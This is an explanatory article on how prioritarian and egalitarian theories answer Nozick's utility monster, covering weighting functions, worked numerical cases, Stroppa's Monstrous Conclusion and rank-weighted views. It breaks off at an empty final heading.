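# Prioritarian and egalitarian responses to Nozick's utility monster

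## The utility monster and two ways of favouring the worse off

The utility monster is an imaginary being that gets far more well-being out of any resource than anyone else could. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, understood here as the view that the outcome with the larger sum of well-being is better. Well-being means how well a life goes for whoever lives it. If the monster always gains more than other people lose, the sum grows each time someone gives the monster something, until the others have nothing left.

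Two families of views offer replies to the utility monster. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they discount the monster's gains once it is far better off than everyone else. Egalitarians hold that inequality in how well people's lives go is bad in itself, so they object to a world where one monster flourishes while billions of people are badly off. The two views often support the same verdicts about cases, but for different reasons, and neither immediately settles how large a gain to the monster would have to be to outweigh the losses to everyone else.

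### Nozick's case

The monster takes up two sentences of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in a passage mostly about animals. Just before introducing it, Nozick presents utilitarian reasoning as a table in which each row is a policy, each column is a creature, and each cell holds the net happiness that the policy brings to that creature. The utilitarian adds up each row and picks the policy with the highest total. Every column counts equally, but nothing limits the value in any one cell. A being with "enormously greater gains in utility" than its victims' losses can therefore dominate the total, and the theory seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

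Suppose a hundred people have one loaf of bread each. Losing a loaf lowers a person's well-being by 10 units, and each loaf the utility monster eats raises its well-being by 50. Each transfer therefore raises total well-being by 40 units. After a hundred transfers, the total is 4,000 units higher and the hundred people have no bread. A utilitarian has no reason to stop halfway, because the last transfer adds as much to the total as the first.

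Utilitarians normally have a good answer to the charge that they ignore distribution, and Nozick designed the utility monster to defeat it. Resources usually do less for people who already have plenty. A loaf of bread, for example, does more for someone hungry than for someone with a full larder. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it gives even someone who cares only about total utility a reason to spread resources fairly evenly. But it is a generalisation about how people happen to respond to resources, and the monster is an exception. The monster may gain less from each additional unit, as long as it still gains more than anyone else would. *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?* (Ponthiere 2024) states that, in the pure case, the monster must gain more from the last unit of a resource, when it holds the entire stock, than anyone else would gain from a first unit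 when they have nothing.

So a reply to the monster has to concern well-being itself rather than bread. It has to say that a unit of well-being counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a great deal of it. The figures in this debate accordingly measure well-being, not money or food, and each unit stands for an equal benefit, so a rise from 99 to 100 does as much for a person as a rise from 9 to 10. It is easy to slip back into reading the numbers as incomes, which makes the prioritarian idea seem more obvious than it is.

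### Rights, demands and weights

Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, distinguishes several objections to feeding everyone to a utility monster. One might object that the victims have rights, so nobody may take their food or their lives for another's benefit, or that morality asks too much if it requires people to give up everything they have for a stranger. Both objections apply equally to ordinary cases of sacrifice without a monster. On Chappell's reading, Nozick's example adds the apparent absurdity of letting one individual's interests trump those of everyone else in the world. Only this last objection concerns how to weigh benefits against each other.

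Nozick introduces the monster while defending "side constraints", which are limits on what one may do to a person whatever good would come of it. Prioritarians and egalitarians can accept such limits too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) points out that a theory of which outcomes are better does not by itself determine which acts are right, and that a prioritarian ranking of outcomes can be combined with constraints on action. Someone could therefore think that sacrificing people to the monster would produce the best available outcome and still refuse to do it.

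That would protect the victims without answering the complaint about weights. We can borrow a device that Chappell uses for a different monster and imagine a large pile of resources that nobody owns. Handing it out violates no one's rights and takes no one's property, but a utilitarian must still give the whole pile to the monster. If that still seems wrong, the reason must be how the monster's gains compare with other people's, and giving extra weight to the worse off changes that comparison.

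### Nagel's two children

The standard statement of both views is a lecture that the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave at the University of Kansas in November 1991 and published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995). A few philosophers had defended similar ideas in the 1980s, but Parfit's lecture started the sustained debate. It does not discuss the utility monster. It begins with a parent, a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. In the later reprint Parfit puts figures on the choice:

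| | First child | Second child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The suburb gives the first child 5 more units and the second child 1 fewer. Utilitarians must choose the suburb. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, even though the benefit is smaller, but he allows that this urgency might not be decisive. The first child, who is healthy, is a very mild utility monster because that child is already better off and also gains more from the move.

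An egalitarian can explain Nagel's judgement by the gap between the children, which is 10 in the city and 16 in the suburb. This explanation relies on what Parfit calls the Principle of Equality, that inequality between people is bad in itself. Hardly anyone could hold this principle alone, since it implies that nothing is wrong with a world where everyone is equally miserable. Egalitarians therefore add that it is better if people are better off, and weigh the two considerations against each other. Suppose everyone is at 100, and the alternative puts half the population at 70 and the other half at 200. The winners would gain more than three times what the losers lose, but an egalitarian may still judge the change to be for the worse, because the larger total does not make up for the inequality. An egalitarian can likewise accept that the monster's gains are real and larger than the losses,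 but deny that they are large enough to make up for the inequality. Parfit concedes that there is no principled way to decide how much equality should count against total well-being, so defenders of a particular verdict can only say that it seems right.

The view faces a well-known difficulty, which Parfit named the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then its disappearance must be in one way an improvement, even if a disaster brings the better off down to everyone else's level and helps nobody. In Parfit's starkest example, the view implies that it would be in one way better if the sighted lost their eyes, even if no blind person gained from it. Most egalitarians reply that such a change would be worse overall, but the objection is that it would not be better in any way. The same objection applies if the monster falls ill and sinks to the common level while its uneaten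 food rots. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive. He also noted that people can avoid it if they object to inequality only as an injustice in how someone has acted, and not as a bad feature of outcomes.

### The Priority View

Parfit's alternative keeps Nagel's verdict but drops the concern with gaps between people. On the Priority View, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, in a sense because they are higher up than others, but they would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them. Similarly, a benefit to someone badly off matters more because of that person's low absolute level, and would matter as much if no one else were better off. A prioritarian therefore sees only a loss when the monster falls ill and nobody gains.

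Parfit also compares the view to the utilitarian argument about resources. Just as resources have diminishing marginal utility, utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance". Diminishing marginal utility is an empirical regularity, which Parfit notes is "not a universal law", and a being that converts resources into utility efficiently enough would be an exception to it. Diminishing moral importance is a moral claim, so no empirical discovery can refute it. However efficient Nozick's monster is, each further unit of its well-being counts for less than the one before. The Priority View can therefore seem well suited as a reply to Nozick, and Chappell suggests that the example draws much of its force from prioritarian intuitions.

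Although the monster's gains count for less on the Priority View, they can still outweigh what others would lose. Parfit writes in the lecture that what a worse-off person stands to gain "could be morally outweighed by sufficient benefits to the better off", and that to decide what would be sufficient "we must simply use our judgement". He also discusses John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives absolute priority to the worst-off group, in an appendix. There he calls such priority too extreme for anyone who is not also moved by equality, and asks why the smallest benefit to the worst off should count infinitely more than much greater benefits to others. On the Priority View as Parfit states it, the monster therefore needs a larger gain than it would under utilitarianism, but Nozick's description puts no limit on what it can gain.

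### The formula

Later writers made the view exact. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as standard, the value of an outcome with N people is

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

where w₁ is the first person's lifetime well-being, and so on, and g is a weighting function that turns a person's well-being into its moral value. Utilitarianism adds up the w's themselves. For a prioritarian, g must be strictly increasing, so that more well-being for anyone always makes the outcome better if nobody else is affected. It must also be strictly concave, which means that its slope falls as well-being rises and each further unit adds less. Parfit never wrote the formula down, though what he says about absolute levels fits it. Each person's term depends on that person's well-being and nobody else's, so people whom a choice leaves untouched cannot alter which outcome is better. Philosophers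 call this condition separability.

A concave g does not guarantee Nagel's answer. The city is better only if raising the second child from 9 to 10 adds more value than raising the first from 20 to 25. With the square root as g, the city scores about 7.63 and the suburb 8, so this prioritarian chooses the suburb, as the utilitarian does. With g(w) = −1/w, whose slope falls off faster, the city scores −0.150 and the suburb −0.151, so the city is narrowly better. Prioritarianism is a family of rankings, one for each admissible g, and these rankings differ even in this two-child case. The verdict on the monster depends on how g behaves at very high levels of well-being.

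Egalitarians can also use this formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any ranking of this form can be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality, so an egalitarian could accept the same verdicts for different reasons from the prioritarian's. Where the two share a ranking, the monster fares the same under both. It could fare differently only under egalitarian rankings of another form, such as those that weight people by their place in the order from worst off to best off.

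### Could there be such a monster?

Responses to the monster may be unnecessary if it makes no sense. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) called it "a deep impossibility", meaning that it could exist only if the laws of nature were very different. Several billion people live on starvation rations so that the monster can have everything else, and a small fraction of what it has would relieve them. For this to maximise total well-being, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as worth living as the best life anyone knows. Parfit compares this gap to the one between a human life at its best and the life of a barely conscious creature, such as an oyster, and finds that we cannot imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way". A utilitarian might add that the monster is more like a god, and that in its presence our belief in a right to equality with it might begin to waver.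 Parfit grants that this reply has some force, but also that even a deeply impossible case is a partial test of a principle.

Chappell suggests that, because of this difficulty, readers who try to picture the monster may instead picture a creature with an ordinary limit on its happiness. They would then be right to judge that giving it everything would be a terrible waste, and utilitarians would agree, since total happiness would fall.

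Ponthiere denies that the monster needs a wonderful life. Utilitarians would give it resources because its well-being rises sharply with them, however low that well-being is. If we subtract a large constant from the monster's well-being at every level of resources, the utilitarian division stays the same, though the monster may now be worse off than its victims. This is correct, and awkward for prioritarians, because they discount only benefits to the well off. But Parfit's problem of scale remains, because if billions of people lose, the monster must still gain more than their combined losses, wherever it starts. Ponthiere accepts that no single long-lived person could realistically be a utility monster, and looks to large groups instead.

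Luca Stroppa's *The Monstrous Conclusion* (2024) responds more directly to the objection that the monster is unimaginable. Stroppa discusses a claim related to Nozick's case, that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one consisting of a single being. Stroppa sees no clear reason why the laws of nature should cap anyone's well-being, and argues that if there is a cap, a theory worked out without one loses nothing, because the part below the cap still applies. Stroppa also points out that nobody can picture a vast number of people, yet philosophers readily judge that no number of barely worthwhile lives would be better than a large population of excellent ones. Likewise, we may fail to grasp how good the monster's life is and still grasp that no amount of goodness in it would make the monster alone better than a large, happy population.

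A utilitarian can question whether people really grasp this case or are only extending a judgement they formed about lives of a familiar size. But those who agree with Stroppa cannot accept the Priority View as Parfit left it, because a discount that only shrinks the monster's gains still lets a large enough gain outweigh other people's losses.

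## How far diminishing weight holds the monster back

How large the monster's gain has to be depends on how far the slope of the weighting function g falls, which concavity alone does not determine.

The slope of w + √w falls towards 1 as well-being rises, so each unit of well-being given to the monster adds at least 1 to the total, however well off the monster already is. The slopes of √w and log w fall towards zero, but the functions grow without limit, so the monster can still add any amount of moral value if it gains enough well-being. The slope of w/(w + 100) also falls towards zero, but the function stays below 1, so no life, however good, can add more than that to the total.

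### A million victims

Suppose a million people and the monster all start at a well-being of 100. The sacrifice would bring each of the million down to 10 and raise the monster to a higher level, M. On the prioritarian formula, the sacrifice makes the outcome better if the monster's gain in g exceeds the million people's combined loss in g.

| g(w) | Loss in g per victim | The sacrifice is better once M passes |
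|---|---|---|
| w (utilitarian) | 90 | about 90 million |
| w + √w | 96.84 | about 97 million |
| √w | 6.84 | about 4.7 × 10¹³ |
| log w (base 10) | 1 | 10 to the power 1,000,002 |
| w/(w + 100) | 0.41 | never |

With the square root, for example, each victim's contribution falls from 10 to about 3.16, a loss of 6.84. A million such losses total 6.84 million, so √M must be about that large to offset them, which makes M roughly 47 trillion.

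A prioritarian who chooses w + √w has barely answered Nozick, because the required M is less than 8 per cent above the utilitarian one. Under the square root, it is about 520,000 times the utilitarian figure. Under the logarithm, it has more than a million digits, which in practice rules out making the million suffer. But Nozick's objection is about what a theory implies in an imaginary case, and even the logarithm implies that the million should suffer if M is large enough. Doubling the number of victims to two million doubles the required M under w + √w, quadruples it under the square root, and roughly squares it under the logarithm.

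Only the last function in the table rules out the sacrifice for every value of M. Each victim's contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.09, a combined loss of about 409,000. The monster's contribution starts at 0.5 and can never reach 1, so it rises by less than 0.5.

This ceiling protects large groups but not small ones. A single victim loses 0.41, which the monster's gain exceeds once M passes 1,000. Two victims lose 0.82 between them, more than the monster could ever gain. If each victim loses only one unit, falling from 100 to 99, the monster's gain can outweigh the losses of 198 victims but not 199.

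The group has to be larger if the ceiling takes effect at higher levels of well-being. If the 100 in the formula is replaced with a million, a large enough gain to the monster can outweigh the losses of 11,111 people who each fall from 100 to 10. If it is replaced with 90 million, the gain can outweigh the losses of the whole million. The function −1/w, which favoured the city in Nagel's case, is at the other extreme. Its ceiling is zero, so a monster at 100 can add at most 0.01, while a single victim's fall from 100 to 10 subtracts 0.09. No gain to that monster would justify even one such fall. So a prioritarian who wants to protect a particular group has to say both that there is a ceiling and where it takes effect.

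A ceiling on the moral value of one person's well-being does not guarantee much priority for the worse off at ordinary levels. The function w/(w + 100) has such a ceiling, and under it, sacrificing the million people to the monster would never be justified. Yet in Nagel's case it ranks the suburb, which is better for the healthy child, above the city, which is better for the disabled child, by 0.283 to 0.258.

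### The Monstrous Conclusion

Nozick's monster takes things from people who already exist. Stroppa instead compares whole populations, and calls the claim that every population is worse than some lone being the Monstrous Conclusion. One outcome might contain a hundred billion people with excellent lives, free of pain and oppression, and the other only the monster. The two outcomes need not have anyone in common, so nobody has to be harmed, and a world with one inhabitant contains no inequality. If the monster's world still seems worse, neither harm nor inequality can explain why. Egalitarians who object to Nozick's monster only because of the gap between it and everyone else would then need a different objection to this case.

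If the hundred billion people each have a well-being of 100, then on the total view, which ranks populations by their sum of well-being, a monster above 10 trillion is better than all of them. On the average view, a lone monster at 101 is already better, because its average is higher. A prioritarian who adds up square roots counts 10 for each person, a trillion in all, and so prefers the monster once it passes 10²⁴. The same reasoning works for any g that grows without limit, because a finite population has a finite total, which a single life can exceed if its well-being is high enough. Stroppa finds the same result for views that combine totals with averages, and for views that count a life as a positive contribution only above some critical level, because they too set no limit on how much one life can add.

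If a life at welfare level w contributes w/(w + 100), any monster contributes less than 1, while two people at 100 together contribute 1. The Monstrous Conclusion is therefore false on this view, but the view may seem to limit the monster too much, since it implies that two people with decent lives are better than one being with a life of any quality.

A defender can choose a less severe ceiling, since Stroppa requires only that some population be better than every lone monster. If a million replaces 100 in the formula, a population at 100 needs 10,001 people to be sure of beating any monster. But that change almost removes the priority given to the worse off among ordinary people. Under the original function, a small benefit to someone at 10 counts for about 3.3 times as much as the same benefit to someone at 100, and under the revised one only about 1.0002 times as much. A more complicated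 g could give strong priority at low levels and approach its ceiling only at very high ones, but its defender would have to justify both features.

### From priority to a ceiling

Stroppa uses the name "Asymptotic Prioritarianism" for prioritarianism with a ceiling, and argues that prioritarians who adopt it have to accept only a little more than they should accept already.

The argument starts from the premise that a serious prioritarian must do more than use priority to the worse off as a tie-breaker. Stroppa regards someone who favours the worse off only when the benefits are exactly equal, and otherwise always chooses the larger benefit, as a prioritarian in name only. A real prioritarian would rather give 100 units to someone at welfare level 10 than 101 units to someone at 1,000, and should say the same when the two people are at 1,000 and 100,000, and so on upwards. Under this condition,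 called Non-trivial Priority throughout the Welfare Range, there is some multiplier m greater than 1 such that, for any benefit and any person, it is better to give that person the benefit than to give m times as much to somebody sufficiently better off.

The function w + √w gives the right answers for the pairs just mentioned but fails this test at higher levels. For someone at 100,000, 100 units add only about 100.16 to the total, while 101 units add more than 101 for anyone, however well off. Giving w a smaller multiplier only moves the failure to a higher level. The square root, the logarithm and w/(w + 100) all pass the test.

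Stroppa then applies the principle repeatedly. With a multiplier of 1.01, one unit for a given person is better than 1.01 units for someone much better off, which is better than 1.01² units for someone better off still. After 695 steps the multiplier exceeds 1,000. If "better than" is transitive, one unit for the person at the bottom is better than 1,000 units for the person at the top, and more steps would extend this to any multiple. This gives the Trade-off Condition, which states that for any benefit to a given person, and any multiple of it, there is a level of well-being so high that the multiplied benefit to someone at that level matters less to the value of the outcome than the original benefit.

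Stroppa finds this troubling because it sets no limit on how much well-being can be sacrificed for priority, but accepts it as a consequence of taking priority seriously. Under the square root function, one unit for a person at 100 outweighs 1,000 units for a person at 101 million, but not 1,010 units, so a large enough benefit to the better-off person can still outweigh a small benefit to the worse-off one.

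A ceiling removes this last possibility. Under the Absolute Priority Condition, for any benefit to a given person, there is a level so high that no benefit to someone at that level, however large, would matter more. Under w/(w + 100), raising a person from 100 to 101 adds 1/402. Someone at 40,100 is 1/402 below the ceiling and can never reach it. One unit for the first person therefore outweighs any gain to someone at or above 40,100.

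In Stroppa's account, the two conditions differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Under the Trade-off Condition, for any larger benefit there is some level at which it loses to the smaller one. Under the Absolute Priority Condition, there is a single level at which every larger benefit loses, whatever its size. This account is formally correct but may understate the difference. A prioritarian without a ceiling can say that a large enough gain to any particular person would justify a small loss to someone else, whereas with a ceiling there are some people for whom no gain would be large enough.

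The new condition also resembles Rawls's absolute priority, which Parfit found too extreme, but it is milder because it applies only where the gap between two people is large enough and it lets the number of people count. Two people at 40,100 can together gain more than 1/402, so large enough benefits to both would outweigh the single unit. For the same reason, a ceiling on each life does not in general protect against many monsters at once.

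### Whether anything weaker would do

If the value of an outcome is a sum of g's, only a ceiling on g avoids the Monstrous Conclusion. Stroppa also gives an argument that does not start from this formula. Suppose there is a population whose world is never worse than a lone monster's, however well off the monster is. Now suppose the same people are so miserable that some monster's world is better than theirs. Their lives improve in small steps, one person at a time, until they return to their original level, and the monster gains an enormous amount at each step. The monster's world is better at the start but not at the end, so at some step a small improvement for one person must have counted for at least as much as an enormous one for the monster, however large we made the monster's gains.

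This shows that small benefits must have such power at some levels of well-being, whereas the Absolute Priority Condition says they have it at every level. Stroppa prefers the general version because a restricted one needs a boundary between levels where small benefits have this power and levels where they don't, and no boundary seems defensible. Sufficientarianism has the same problem with its threshold for having enough. It gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, and in its simplest form it ranks populations by how many people have enough, so any two people with enough outrank the monster. But someone just below the threshold then takes priority over someone just above it, whatever is at stake for each, even though their lives are almost equally good.

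A function that rises normally and then goes flat would also stop the monster. But it would imply that nothing is gained when a person above the flat point becomes better off, which violates the requirement that g be strictly increasing. A curve that approaches a ceiling without reaching it avoids both the boundary and this implication.

Philosophers have published little on the argument since it appeared in 2024. In December 2025 the PhilArchive entry for Stroppa's paper listed no citations.

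### More people with worse lives

If one excellent life can contribute only a limited amount of value, a crowd of poor lives can more easily contribute more. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that for any population with excellent lives, there is a better, much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. The total view implies this because enough small amounts add up to more than any given sum. Prioritarians who add up priority-weighted well-being are in a worse position, because they must sometimes prefer the larger population even when it contains less total well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this happens because well-being counts for more at lower levels, which is where the larger population's well-being falls.

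Let 0 be the level at which a life stops being worth living, and let a life at 1 be barely worth living. If a life at level w contributes w/(w + 100), one person at 1,000 contributes 0.909 and a person at 1 contributes 0.0099. Ninety-two people at 1 are therefore better than one person at 1,000, even though their total well-being is less than a tenth of that person's. A total utilitarian would require more than a thousand people at 1.

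Any concave g that gives a life at 0 no value has implications of this sort, and at these levels the square root needs only 32 people. The ceiling also means that a fixed number of people at 1 can outweigh a better life, however good that life is. A hundred and one people at 1 contribute exactly 1, more than any single life could. So a population of ten billion, however good their lives are, is worse than a population of 1.01 trillion whose lives are barely worth living.

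Stroppa agrees that this makes simply adding up the g's unpromising, and proposes combining the ceiling with other theories of population. Averaging the g's avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but brings back the monster, because in a world where the monster lives alone, the average is its own g.

Critical-level views do better by subtracting g(c) from each person's contribution, where c is a level above 0 that a life must exceed to improve the outcome. If c is 10 and g(w) is still w/(w + 100), a life at 1 contributes −0.08, so no number of such lives improves the outcome. The monster contributes less than 0.91, and three people at 100 together contribute 1.23, so the Monstrous Conclusion is still false. But adding a person at 1, whose life is worth living, makes the outcome worse even if it affects nobody else.

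Stroppa's other suggestion is that each additional person at a given level of well-being should also count for less than the last, with a limit on their combined weight that is higher for better lives. Barely worthwhile lives, however many there were, could then never count for more than the limit for such lives, and no single life could count for more than the limit for one person. Stroppa thinks both combinations deserve further work but endorses neither, because each inherits problems from the theory it borrows.

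Prioritarians could instead follow Parfit, who came to hold that the Priority View does not apply where different people would exist in different outcomes. With this restriction, the view no longer implies the Repugnant Conclusion or the Monstrous Conclusion. The restriction does not affect Nozick's own case, however, because the same million people exist whether or not the monster eats. A prioritarian who accepts it still needs the ceiling to forbid the sacrifice at every M.

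### Whether a ceiling only rescales well-being

A utilitarian may suspect that the prioritarian's ceiling only limits how good a life can be, which a utilitarian could have said from the beginning. If a person's well-being is redefined as w* = w/(w + 100), then adding up w* is utilitarianism, and it ranks every outcome exactly as the prioritarian does. The same redefinition works for any concave g. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, raises a doubt about whether prioritarianism is intelligible at all.

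Prioritarians reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that the two measures disagree about the size of benefits. On the original measure, rising from 100 to 101 benefits a person as much as rising from 40,100 to 40,101. On the new measure, w*, the first benefit is about 40,000 times larger than the second. At most one of these can be correct, and we should decide which by asking what makes a life go well, before asking how to rank outcomes. Adopting w* reverses this order, since the only reason to adopt it is that it reproduces a moral ranking.

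Rescaling also changes the case. On w*, a monster that starts at 100 can gain at most half a unit, which is less than the combined loss of two of its victims, so it is no longer the being that Nozick described. A utilitarian who adopts w* denies that such a being is possible, because well-being on that scale has an upper limit. The prioritarian grants that the monster gains as much as Nozick says but holds that most of the gain has little moral importance.

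That disagreement is real only if there is an independent way to tell that two benefits are equal, and finding one is not easy. Economists often derive a scale of utility from people's preferences among gambles. Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that this method does not guarantee that the scale measures well-being, and he calls the choice of measure a central issue in judging whether prioritarianism is credible.

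Length of life may offer an independent measure of well-being. Suppose that each additional happy year is as good for the person who lives it as the year before. Then we can count well-being in happy years, and a being that lives long enough can reach any level. Under Asymptotic Prioritarianism, its later years would add less and less to the value of the outcome, even though they are as good for it as the earlier ones, and all of them together would add only a limited amount. Philosophers disagree about the supposition, and some hold that beyond a certain point more years no longer improve a life. If they are right, this kind of monster cannot exist, and we don't need a ceiling on moral value to stop it.

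## Weights that depend on rank or on group

An egalitarian weighs the monster's gains by how well off other people are, as well as the monster itself, because those gains widen the gap between it and everyone else.

### A charge for inequality

The simplest view of this kind adds up everyone's well-being and subtracts a penalty proportional to the gap between each pair of people. In the example of the million people and the monster, if the monster gains one unit of well-being and nobody else's changes, the total rises by 1 and a million gaps each widen by 1. The gain improves the outcome if the penalty is less than a millionth of a unit of well-being per unit of gap. If the penalty is larger than that, the gain makes the outcome worse, even though it harms nobody.

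The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the view with the smaller penalty for inequality moderate pluralist egalitarianism, and the view with the larger penalty strong pluralist egalitarianism. Moderates never prefer, all things considered, an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody, while strong egalitarians sometimes do if it is sufficiently more equal.

A strong egalitarian with a fixed penalty for inequality has a complete answer to Nozick, since the sacrifice becomes worse the more the monster gains. But this egalitarian must also say that the world would become worse overall if the monster discovered a source of bliss that nobody else could use, even though there would be no victims. Moderates avoid that verdict, so they must hold that each further unit of well-being for the monster adds some value overall. If each unit adds the same amount, a large enough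 gain will outweigh the million people's losses. A moderate who wants to forbid the sacrifice however much the monster gains therefore needs a limit on the total value its gains can add, just as a prioritarian does.

### Weights by rank

Rank-weighted views, which economists call generalized Gini rankings, order people from worst off to best off and multiply each person's well-being by a fixed weight that is smaller for those who are better off. With a million victims and one monster, the weights could run from 1,000,001 for the worst off down to 1 for the best off. This gives the same ranking as taking total well-being and subtracting 1/1,000,002 of the gap between each pair of people, so the view only just counts as moderate.

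Each victim loses 90 units, and the victims' weights average about 500,000, so their total weighted loss is about 45 trillion. The monster has a weight of 1, so it must gain about 45 trillion units to make up for this loss, roughly 500,000 times what a utilitarian would require.

That is close to the figure for the square root, but the two discounts work differently. Under the square root, the monster's gains count for less as it becomes better off, regardless of who else exists. Under rank weights, once the monster is the best off, every further unit counts equally, and the discount depends only on how many people are below it. With a single victim, the weights are 2 and 1, and a gain of just over 180 is enough.

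Steeper weights increase the required gain. If each person's weight is double that of the next better-off person, the required gain has more than 300,000 digits. But the best-off person's weight is always above zero, so some gain is always large enough.

Leximin ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, using the next worst off only to break ties. It rejects the sacrifice for every value of M, because the sacrifice leaves the worst off at 10 instead of 100. It would reject the sacrifice even if only one person lost anything and fell from 100 to 99. *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber 2014) studies views on which weights shrink by a constant factor from each rank to the next, and shows that a version of leximin is the limit as that factor becomes extreme.

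But leximin would also block almost anyone else's gains in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a group of people who share a serious chronic illness, one of whom, Darsh, also has occasional tension headaches. A pill can either cure everyone else in the group or stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse. Leximin requires giving Darsh the pill, however many others it could cure.

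### Ruining the monster

Egalitarians still face the Levelling Down Objection, since they must see something good in the monster's ruin even if it helps nobody. Larry Temkin accepts this implication. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the objection gets most of its force from the Slogan, his name for the principle that an outcome can be better or worse in some respect only if it is better or worse for somebody.

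Temkin offers counterexamples that have nothing to do with equality. In one afterlife, saints fare better than sinners, as they deserve. In another, the saints fare just as well, but the sinners fare better than the saints. The second afterlife is worse for nobody, yet many people think it is bad in some way. Or suppose a generation uses up natural resources and has children straight away, when it could have conserved the resources and had children later. The later children would have been different people with better lives, so the choice is worse for nobody who ever lives. It still seems the worse choice.

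If the Slogan is false, ruining the monster could make the world fairer without benefiting anyone. Temkin thinks it unfair for people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, as the monster's neighbours are. He does not conclude that anyone should ruin the monster: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

Temkin's argument removes one reason for finding levelling down absurd, but people can find it absurd without relying on the Slogan. In a reply given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Nils Holtug compares a population at levels 1, 1, 5 and 5 with one at 3, 7, 10 and 15. It is hard to see how a concern for distributive justice could favour the first population in any respect, when its worst-off members are so much worse off.

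Some egalitarians reply that prioritarians have the same problem. Temkin reports Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarians also reject the thought behind the Slogan, because they hold that two equal benefits can improve an outcome by different amounts. How much better an outcome is then depends on more than how much people benefit. This is a fair point against prioritarians who rely on the Slogan, but it does not show that they must see anything good in the monster's ruin.

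Persson offers another argument for this. Suppose the monster is at 10,000 and a hundred people are at 100, with the square root as g. The total moral value is 1,100, or 0.055 per unit of well-being. If the monster falls to 100, the total drops to 1,010 but the average per unit rises to 0.1, so the second outcome seems better in one respect. Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, replies that prioritarians attach no value to this average. The second outcome might also have a higher proportion of people who like scrambled eggs, which would not matter to prioritarians either. Weber's reply seems right, since prioritarians care about the total, which has fallen. Egalitarians cannot give the same reply, because they value equality.

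### Strangers on another planet

Rank weights have another drawback, because a person's rank depends on how well off everyone else is. Suppose the monster is at 1,000 units and a single victim is at 100. A transfer would take 10 units from the victim and give the monster 25. It would make no difference to a thousand strangers on a distant planet. Yet if the weights run from 1,002 for the worst off to 1 for the best off, whether the transfer counts as an improvement depends on how well off those strangers are.

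| Strangers' level | Victim's weight | Monster's weight | Weighted loss | Weighted gain | The transfer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | better |
| 500 | 1,002 | 1 | 10,020 | 25 | worse |
| 5,000 | 1,002 | 1,001 | 10,020 | 25,025 | better |

Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, after Parfit's remark that research into the lives of the ancient Egyptians cannot be relevant to whether we should have children now. Prioritarianism and leximin avoid it because they satisfy separability.

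Temkin thinks that how well off people are compared with others can matter. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants need the minerals. Temkin holds that the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more if the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe than if they are better off, even though the minerals would benefit the inhabitants equally in both cases. Prioritarians can reply that the benefit is worth the same either way, and that the difference is whether there is reason to regret that the minerals cannot go to somebody needier.

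The economist Marcus Pivato (2018) defends a broad family of rank-dependent views in *Rank-additive population axiology*, but acknowledges that we cannot assign ranks even to people alive today without knowing how everyone else's life goes. He considers ignoring the dead, or everyone who lived before some fixed date, but finds problems with both. He prefers to treat unknown lives like any other uncertainty. He would also treat different ranks as similarly as possible and rely on concavity to favour the worse off, which brings his view close to prioritarianism.

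A large population of strangers may have the same effect. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that when enough people are unaffected by a choice, many views that do not simply add up a value for each person converge with views that do. This should happen with the weights used here, because a person's weight is roughly the number of people at or above that person's level. If almost all of those people are strangers, changes to a few people hardly affect the count, so each person's weight depends almost entirely on that person's own level. A monster would then count for very little if it were far above every stranger, but not if many strangers were above it.

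### Pivato's condition

Pivato proposes "No utility monsters" as a formal condition on theories of population. It requires that for any number N there is some population better than every population of N people, however well off those N people are. Fixed rank weights fail this condition unless something else limits the value of well-being. A monster that lives alone is also the worst-off person in its world, so it gets the largest weight, and its value grows without limit as its well-being increases.

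A prioritarian view with a ceiling on each person's contribution satisfies the condition. Under w/(w + 100), for example, 2N people at 100 have more total value than any N monsters. Pivato regards this solution as obvious and offers a more flexible one, in which each rank has its own ceiling. In his example, the best-off person can contribute at most 1, the second best off at most 2, and so on. The total value of any fixed number of monsters is then limited, and a large enough population can exceed it.

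Stroppa thinks the condition is too strong. A theory would violate it by implying that, for some very large N, every population is worse than some population of N people. That implication is not monstrous if N is in the billions and all those people flourish. Stroppa therefore applies the condition only to a single being, or perhaps a small group. He also thinks dependence on strangers is reason enough to reject a theory, so he prefers one ceiling for everybody.

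Rank weights can also give too little weight to well-off people. Pivato considers weights that shrink fast enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If a world already contains enough people at 100, these weights make it better to raise 50 others from 99 to 100 than to add a trillion people at 1,000,000.

### Many monsters at once

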